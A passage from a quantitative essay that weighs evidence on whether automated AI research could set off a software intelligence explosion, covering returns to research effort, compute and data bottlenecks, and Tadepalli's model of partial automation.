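A newer estimate, by Tadepalli, is closer to the threshold. He estimates that r is 1.07 for gains in efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, an explosion requires both a high enough r and AI taking over the remaining research tasks fast enough. The published rates of efficiency progress he uses differ by a factor of ten. He calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs would.

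### How soon progress would be ten times faster

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's numbers would mean after full automation. Across the three AI fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

For progress to become ten times faster, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency doubles through better software. The nine doublings together take

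4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the equation still held, *A* would become infinite about two months later, which is unrealistic, so the calculation stops here.

The weak point is the value of λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. But λ is in the equation to allow for duplicated work, which would make the speedup less than double. Larger teams could be more productive per person, for instance because people can specialise, but the review that Erdil and colleagues cite suggests they are less productive.

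The data barely constrain λ. If effort and efficiency both grow steadily, their growth rates determine the ratio λ/β but not λ and β separately. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues got a central estimate of 1.41 for λ, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their estimates of the separate exponents are unreliable, and they trust the ratio more.

If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' two figures, then β is 0.72 and each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times faster after 12 doublings, or about 23 months. If duplication is stronger and λ is 0.5, the same speedup takes about 44 months with the same r. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly also depends on λ.

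The result is even more sensitive to r when r is near 1. The table below uses the same method with λ set to 1.

| r | Rise in efficiency before progress is ten times faster | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 2,000 trillion-fold | 7.6 years |
| 1.2 | 1 million-fold | 37 months |
| 1.39 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 1.9 | 130-fold | 14 months |

If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central value, progress would accelerate, but for years it would be hard to tell apart from steady exponential growth. Efficiency would almost certainly reach a physical limit long before progress was ten times faster. An r just above 1 is therefore enough for self-sustaining acceleration in the equation, but not for a software intelligence explosion.

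All these times are too long because they assume progress starts at today's pace, although full automation would add a huge number of researchers at once. Forethought guesses that this alone could shorten the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the 23 months would shrink to about five, and progress would end up ten times faster than this higher starting pace.

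### Gains that came from growing compute

AI companies' stock of chips grew very quickly over the years these estimates cover. If some of the measured efficiency gains came from that growth, r would be lower with a fixed stock.

Ho and other researchers estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that training language models became about 20,000 times more efficient in nine years, which is the figure usually cited. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced such gains. They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components saved less than half the computation, and together they reduced it less than tenfold.

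The researchers then compared two designs at several sizes. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design current language models use. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

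Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the amounts of computation that companies used in 2023 and estimate that the switch to transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scale, produced a further 3.7-fold gain. Counted in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain since 2012, which they estimate at 3,360-fold.

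The extrapolation is long because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Researchers also disagree about how much the transformer contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes a sevenfold gain to it, about 20% of the total gain when counted in doublings, whereas Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to it.

Using more computation can also make AI designs seem to improve when nothing new has been invented. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same design every year with more and more computation. The design is a transformer in which only part of the network works on each word. Its efficiency would seem to grow by 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Even the growth measured against the LSTM would stop if the company stopped adding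 computation.

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier figure of a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 14.4 doublings. For small models, they can find a gain of at most about 76-fold, or 6.2 doublings. By a rough calculation, if the research effort was the same, using the smaller number would cut the estimate of r for language models from 1.9 to about 0.8.

That correction is too large for a leading AI company. Even with a fixed stock of chips, the company would still work at a very large scale, so it would immediately get the full large-scale benefit of an invention like the transformer. It would lose only the part of past progress that came from scaling up afterwards. Whitfill has argued that properly separating the effects of scale and efficiency may reduce the measured gain about tenfold. Because r depends on the number of doublings, that would lower r by only about a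 quarter, from 1.9 to 1.5 for language models. In a field with an r of 1.2, the same proportional cut would bring r below 1.

A fixed stock of chips could also make inventions harder to find. An idea that works well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test, or even make results worse. Forethought adds that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale, so a company that stayed at one scale would run out of them sooner. Experiments also need chips, and allowing for that constraint lowers r again.

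### What counts as effort

The number of authors is an imperfect measure of research effort. Authors differ in ability and in how much time they spend on a subject, and AI companies do not publish everything they discover. Ideas also cross between fields. The transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, shortcuts between layers of a network that draw heavily on earlier work in computer vision. Counting only authors who write about language leaves out the vision researchers who developed these connections.

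The effect on r depends on how fast the uncounted effort grew. If the number of researchers outside the count rose at the same rate as the number inside it, leaving them out doesn't change r. A narrow definition of a new field usually exaggerates the growth in effort, because the field starts with so few people, and this makes r look too low. Forethought gets a much higher value from very broad measures. The typical family of computer algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of 4. Forethought advises taking this result with "an especially large grain of salt", since it compares worldwide progress with American jobs and degrees.

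Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from late 2022 to 2025, rather than on papers. Compute doubled about 1.9 times a year and staff about 1.2 times. They gave compute two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research costs, so total effort doubled about 1.7 times a year. Training efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, so r is roughly 0.96.

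This estimate has the opposite problem to the broad one because it leaves out research at universities and other companies, which OpenAI benefits from. Staff and compute there probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r. But the estimate uses a real AI company's inputs, and it falls just below the threshold even though it counts growth in chips as part of the effort.

### What counts as progress

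Most estimates of r for AI measure how efficiently companies train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently they run them. The two kinds of efficiency may improve at similar rates. Forethought reports that in image recognition, the computation needed to run a model to a given standard halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and the computation needed to train one halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, running costs appear to have fallen faster. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Better chips caused part of that fall, though, and nobody has yet estimated r from running efficiency in language models.

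A company can also use a gain in training efficiency to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. *E* then stays proportional to *A* only if a model trained with twice the effective computation does the work of twice as many researchers, and there is no particular reason why it should. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, a gain in ability is worth more than the equation implies, and the true r is higher.

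Estimates based on training also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, such as further training on particular tasks, better prompts and software that lets the model use tools. Forethought cites a study in which individual techniques often improved performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training computation, although these models cost much more to run.

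A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, or more than two years of progress if training efficiency doubles every eight months. But r would rise permanently only if companies kept finding techniques of similar value without a matching increase in effort.

Eth and Davidson think improvements after the main training run could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress relied on a growing supply of chips. Both adjustments are judgements and are as large as the differences between the published estimates.

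### How long r could stay above 1

There must be some limit to what AI can do with a fixed amount of hardware, and r falls to zero as software approaches that limit. Whether an explosion happens depends on how far away the limit still is when AI takes over the research.

Forethought argues that the limit to these gains is probably distant. Humans were the first species able to do science, but that doesn't mean they are as intelligent as anything can be. The first AI systems to match human researchers will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation for training than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be a lot of room to make training more efficient. This is a good argument that large gains are possible, but it is weaker evidence about r, because research could become steadily harder long before it reaches a limit.

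If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, efficiency has to rise about 3,900-fold before progress is ten times faster. That is slightly more than the total gain Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023, when the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold every year.

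## Experiments and data: whether more thinking can replace them

In the calculations so far, the research workforce grows but has no more chips for testing its ideas. Researchers often cannot tell in advance which ideas will improve a model, so they test them by training a model and measuring the result. A million automated researchers would have to share the limited number of experiments their company's chips could run.

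AI companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that these runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that were never released.

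In 2024 that remainder was about $4.5 billion at OpenAI. That would be $4.5 million each for 1,000 researchers, but only $4,500 each for a million, enough to rent one chip for two to four months at the prices Denain and Wu assume. The million researchers would need additional chips to run on.

Knowledge can replace some experiments. A company that trails the leaders can learn from them which ideas work, so it should be able to put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that expectation and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

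### A ceiling on the speed of progress

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other, the constant-elasticity production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour. Each equals 1 at its present level. The weight α sets how much compute matters today, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace it. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so when ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and compute and labour are complements.

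Suppose compute stays at 1, the weights are equal, and labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

Y = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

With ρ at −0.2, that is 2⁵, or 32. Progress could become at most 32 times faster than today, however many researchers the company added. The table gives the speed of progress for other values.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
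|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.7 | 0.59 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Researchers at Epoch AI raised this form of the objection, using an estimate of about 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100.

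The ceilings also depend on the weights given to compute and labour. Forethought weights them equally, which favours labour. If compute instead has a weight of two thirds, in line with its share of research costs, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4.

Forethought gives several reasons to distrust estimates from factories. The ratio of labour to capital in factory studies typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could raise research labour a thousandfold. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, but this is speculation.

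Factory studies also count workers without measuring how clever or fast they are. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median employee. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could speed up progress more than extra researchers could under the formula.

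Forethought considers a ceiling on the speed-up below ten implausible and doubts one below 30, so it thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. It regards the differences within this range as minor until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. They seem to matter sooner than that, since in the table 1,000 times the labour makes progress ten times faster if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times faster if ρ is 0.

### What four companies bought

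Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies' purchases. They collected yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, fewer than 30 observations in all.

Their method relies on changes in relative prices. When compute becomes cheaper compared with wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more. Suppose the relative price of compute halves. If σ is 1, the company buys twice as much compute per employee and divides its spending as before. If σ is 2, it buys four times as much, so compute takes a larger share of spending. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions and the company buys no more compute per employee at all. As an equation,

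ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to the data and estimated σ from its slope. They took headcounts from a business database and the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They took wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements.

In the first version, the input is total research compute. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and the production function has no ceiling.

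The second version counts only experiments near the size of a company's largest training runs. If the largest run uses 100 units of compute, a company with 1,000 units for research can run ten experiments at full size. If the largest run grows to 1,000 units, the same research compute is enough for only one. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so experiments of this size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies kept paying for them instead of replacing them with people.

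For this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the data are consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Even at the top of the 95% range, about 0.7, the two inputs would be complements.

The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, which assumes they don't. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not change the estimate of σ, and doing so lowers it from 2.58 to about zero. This is evidence against the first version, but it does not show that the second is correct.

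Both versions share a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research that year as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would affect only the constant in the equation if the true ratio never changed, but if it did change, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed.

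Company records could show which of the two versions is right. The most useful records would show how large the experiments behind successful improvements were, and whether that size grew in step with the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on experiments by field and over time. They also propose randomised trials that give teams different amounts of labour and compute. These trials would measure σ more directly.

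### What a fixed stock of chips does to *r*

Whitfill and Wu also show how σ changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r > 1, the same condition as in a model without compute. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

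If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but fixed compute still holds progress back. Ho and Whitfill used this case to correct their estimates of *r*. They put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, which gives labour an elasticity of one third, so

corrected *r* = *r* × (1 − 2/3) = *r* ÷ 3.

The central estimates for the three AI fields fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Even the top of the 90% interval for language models falls from 3.21 to 1.07. On these numbers, full automation would speed up research at first, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

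Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho raised his estimate of the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. A tenfold gain contains 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one, so if research effort grew as before, *r* for language models would rise from 1.9 to 4.0. A third of that is 1.3, which is above the threshold again.

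But Ho also thinks much of the measured gain came from larger training runs and better data, and research labour alone would not reproduce the part that came from larger runs. Overall, he leans towards compute being a strong enough bottleneck to prevent an explosion.

### Whether experiments get cheaper as AI improves

Forethought disputes the assumption behind the threefold cut, that a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of useful experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability, so the number of experiments could grow along with the number of researchers.

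Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier. The company also uses those algorithms in its largest training run, which becomes more capable but still takes as many chips. An experiment at a hundredth of that size also takes as many as before.

A single condition covers both positions. Suppose that research labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and that the number of useful experiments grows as A^g. If *g* is 0, better software does not make useful experiments any cheaper. If *g* is 1, they get cheaper as fast as AI does. With σ at 1 and a weight of two thirds on experiments, research effort grows as A^((2g+1)/3), so progress accelerates if

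*r* × (2*g* + 1) ÷ 3 > 1.

Setting *g* to 0 gives Ho and Whitfill's correction, and setting it to 1 restores the original condition, r > 1. If *r* is 1.39, *g* must be above 0.58, so each doubling of efficiency must allow at least 50% more useful experiments. If *r* is 1.9, 22% more is enough.

Better software may make AI researchers more able as well as more numerous. If research labour grows as A^d, the 1 in the condition becomes *d*. With *r* at 1.39 and no gain in experiments, meeting the condition would require *d* above 2.2, so each doubling of efficiency would have to make the whole automated workforce about 4.5 times as productive. There is no historical record from which to estimate *d*, because discoveries in other fields do not usually make scientists more able.

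Efficiency gains that allow more experiments matter even if thinking can hardly replace experiments. When σ is below 1, the input that grows more slowly limits the rate of progress. If that input is experiments, progress still accelerates as long as *g* × *r* is above 1. With *r* at 1.39, each doubling of efficiency would have to allow about 65% more useful experiments. The ceilings in the table apply only if the number of experiments stays fixed.

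### How well small experiments predict large ones

If researchers can learn as much from a test at a thousandth of full size as from a full-size one, a company can run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu note that a constant advantage of this kind does not change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To change it, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller fractions of the largest run.

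Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But one well-known extrapolation was wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow equally. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments, and also found faults in how the researchers had counted parameters and set up the training. More careful thinking could have caught those faults without larger experiments.

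Small tests can also undervalue the best ideas. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale, and training models to reason at length would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. By contrast, Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Epoch AI reports.

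Improvements can also interact, so their separate gains don't always multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to their models one at a time, multiplying the gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but combining the changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. A company that tested every idea separately could therefore badly misjudge the total.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers have favoured algorithms that work well at large scale because companies kept scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. DeepSeek is a partial example. Epoch AI credits it with new methods that save compute, but adds that testing whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of compute.

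Thinking can also help researchers choose better experiments. Suppose one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. If better judgement raises that to one in 10, the same chips yield twice as many improvements. If every experiment succeeded, the gain would be 20-fold, and better judgement could exceed that only by making each success more valuable.

AI systems already show some of this judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

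However, more AI labour does not automatically bring better ideas. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive. But experiments on NanoGPT are cheap, so the agents more likely ran short of good ideas than of chips.

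### What the past decade suggests

The production function can also be checked against the past. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three. If ρ is −0.4 and labour and compute matter equally today, the formula implies that compute was so scarce relative to labour in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by less than 1%, which is hard to believe. It also implies that compute's share of spending should have fallen as its price fell, but the share rose.

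This is good evidence against treating raw compute as a strong complement to labour, but much weaker evidence against treating the number of frontier-scale experiments as one. That number has changed far less. On the second view, companies had to keep spending more on compute just to run the same number of large experiments.

Forethought replies that the number of such experiments has fallen. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so there was enough compute for fewer experiments close to their size. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past ten years, but it did not.

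This reply has two weaknesses. The world's total supply may be the wrong measure, since a company that increased its training budget a hundredfold could increase its experiment budget as much. And if much of the measured progress in algorithms came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, that progress could have stayed fast even while inventions became rarer. The history makes strictly fixed proportions unlikely but is compatible with a σ somewhat below 1.

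OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed. That left more compute for experiments relative to the size of the largest run. If progress is limited by how many frontier-scale experiments companies can run, this alone should have sped it up, which makes it harder to tell how much of any recent acceleration came from AI systems doing research.

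Forethought's last argument is that AI companies need only one route to better AI that avoids the bottleneck. Large experiments may be essential for new model designs, but less so for software that helps a finished model use tools. A company with abundant labour would move it to whatever work needed the fewest chips. This should prolong progress, but such work may itself yield diminishing returns.

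The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (actual computation multiplied by efficiency) will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, but still puts the chance of a similar rise at about 15%.

### Data as a second scarce input

Models also need data to learn from. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data will probably not accumulate fast enough after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People can also write examples for a model to copy, but they will struggle to do so for tasks beyond human ability.

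How much this matters depends on where past progress came from. *Algorithmic progress in language models* argues that most advances let models learn more from the same data, in which case data should not become a bottleneck. But the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress has come from better data. If Millidge is right, a company has to keep finding or making better data, and even a huge number of researchers would achieve much less without it.

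Companies have improved their data in several ways, and some of the gains are hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering internet text gives a one-time boost. A small model can also learn from the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation. But distillation mainly passes on abilities that the larger model already has, so it helps companies that are catching up more than it helps the leading one.

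Data is also expensive. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. Some of that money pays for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the result. AI systems could help design these environments, so automated researchers would add to the supply of data as well as use it.

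AI models learn best from their own attempts when a computer can check the answers. In mathematics and coding, a model can improve without any human examples by making many attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. How much it can practice then depends mostly on compute. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in biology may have to rely more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world.

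Some AI research can be checked quickly, as in mathematics, and some depends on slow experiments, as in biology. An agent that rewrites a kernel can quickly measure whether the new code runs faster, so it can collect thousands of results with little computing. An agent that designs a new kind of model may need a large training run to test the design. In that kind of work, data is scarce largely because experiments are scarce, since each result is also an example the next AI researcher could learn from.

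Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI systems optimise algorithms from the broad abilities that most economic work requires. A feedback loop based on narrow abilities could speed up AI research while a lack of data kept progress slow elsewhere. But the loop might also overcome the lack of data, for example if the automated researchers discovered algorithms that learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

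## Research that is only partly automated

Even if an AI company hands almost all its research to AI, the few tasks left to people could limit how fast it progresses. If AI writes code and runs experiments almost instantly but people still choose the projects, the company can finish projects only as fast as people choose them.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to economic growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When tasks are complements, plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that improve slowest eventually limit total output. Suppose a research project consists of two tasks that cost $50 each, and AI halves the cost of one of them every year. After five years that task costs $1.56, while the other still costs $50, or 97% of the total. Halving the cheap task's cost again would save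 less than a dollar. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Tadepalli says it is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

But if AI keeps taking over more of people's tasks, the bottleneck shrinks, and research might accelerate even though people always have something left to do. Tadepalli uses a model to calculate how fast the bottleneck has to shrink for this to happen.

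### Capability and efficiency

In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

Both the efficiency and the capability of AI matter for research. More efficient AI is like having more first-year students, and more capable AI is like having students who can do more of Alec Radford's work. A thousand students can run tests all day, but if none of them can design a new kind of model, hiring a thousand more will not produce one. Radford could do every task, but his time is limited.

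How much this limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). If σ is 0.5, the formula is fairly simple:

research capacity = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*)² ÷ *X* + *p*² ÷ *L*]

Here *p* is the share of tasks that only people can do, *L* is the number of human researchers, and *X* is the number of human researchers whose work the AI systems could match on the tasks AI can do. The table applies the formula to a company with 100 human researchers. A capacity of 400 means the company does as much research as 400 people would without AI.

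| Tasks only people can do | AI workforce of 10,000 | AI workforce of 1 million | Unlimited AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 396 | 400 | 400 |
| 10% | 5,525 | 9,920 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,100 | 505,000 | 1 million |

Efficiency gains alone soon stop helping if people still have to do some of the tasks. When they have to do half, for example, making the AI workforce a hundred times larger raises research capacity by only 1%.

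Making AI more capable without enlarging its workforce fails for a different reason. The chips that run AI on a newly automated task have to come from other tasks, so the same workforce is spread more thinly. With an AI workforce of 10,000, capacity can never exceed 10,100, even if AI learns to do every task.

### The two conditions

Research capacity therefore has two upper limits. It cannot exceed *L* + *X*, the total workforce, and it cannot exceed

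*L* ÷ *p*^(1/(1−σ)),

which is what the company could achieve with unlimited AI labour. If people have to do 10% of the tasks, this second limit is 10 times the human staff when σ is 0, 100 times when σ is 0.5, and about 370 times when σ is 0.61. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which comes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, because nobody has estimated σ for research tasks.

To find out when progress accelerates, Tadepalli returns to the standard growth equation, in which the growth rate of AI technology (*A*) is proportional to R^λ ÷ A^β. *R* is now research capacity. Suppose that a 1% improvement in *A* raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ%. The AI workforce then grows as A^η, and the limit set by human tasks rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of the two.

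For the growth rate to keep rising, R^λ has to grow faster than A^β, so both of these conditions must hold:

λη ÷ β > 1 and λμ ÷ [(1 − σ)β] > 1.

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to *A*, η is 1 and the efficiency returns equal the r of the full-automation model.

In this model, *p* never reaches zero, so AI never fully automates research, but an intelligence explosion is still possible if *p* shrinks fast enough. Because a company's progress towards full automation is hard to observe, a condition on the speed of automation is easier to test than a condition that requires full automation.

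### How time horizons stand in for the share of tasks

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli needed to know how fast AI is taking over research tasks. Anthropic has rated automation across its 378 categories of work but published only totals, so he used METR's time horizon instead.

Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He uses 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing to estimate how much research time goes into tasks of each length. Among the longer tasks, he finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. After three doublings, people would do about 6.5% of the work they did before.

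The capability returns then follow from a few growth rates:

1. The time horizon has doubled about 2.8 times a year since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for 46% of that growth, or 1.28 doublings a year. The rest came from growth in training compute, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.
3. With 60% of the remaining work automated at each doubling, the share left to people halves about 1.68 times a year.
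4. Dividing by 1 − σ, which is 0.39, shows that the limit set by human tasks doubles about 4.3 times a year.
5. Research staff at leading companies doubled about 1.24 times a year, and 4.3 ÷ 1.24 is about 3.5. Without rounding, Tadepalli gets 3.45.

For efficiency, the calculation is shorter. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year, and 1.33 ÷ 1.24 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

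The capability figure is based on little data. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli included all tasks over an hour, each doubling of the time horizon automated only about 30% of the remaining work, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 on its own has almost the same effect, and making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5.

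Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A research director may need only an hour to choose between two projects, but an AI system that can complete week-long software tasks may still choose badly. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they provide little evidence about this kind of work.

### What 49% means

Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded one in 56% of the draws, and capability returns exceeded one in 85%. Capability returns had a median of 2.01, well below the 3.45 that his preferred inputs give, and a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only slow efficiency progress prevented one.

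Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, not to express how likely he thinks each value is. The result also depends heavily on how he combined four estimates of efficiency progress. He gave half the weight to an estimate based on falling prices for running models, which by itself would give efficiency returns of 1.36. Another estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give about 0.10.

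The model also omits factors that could change the answer in either direction. It leaves out the compute used for experiments, which could be the scarcest input. If AI chooses research directions better than any person, the model treats it only as more efficient at that task, so it cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. Tadepalli also considers the model unsuitable for studying what happens after full automation.

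His more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle, since its returns were lower in 80% of the draws. But Anthropic's ratings suggest that capability returns may also be lower than he estimates. The share of the company's work that AI led rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly six months, so the share led by people fell by about a quarter. Tadepalli's inputs imply a fall of around 70% over the same period. If the slower rate continued, his formula would give capability returns of about 0.8. This comparison is rough, because a company may keep people in charge of work that AI could already lead, and the AI share was rising quickly.

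### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three elasticities, one for each step of the loop:

- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort rises. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
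- The response of research effort to capability, ε, is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. This is the least certain of the three.
- The response of capability to efficiency is 6.5. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 4.5 points. They inferred this from the effect of training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

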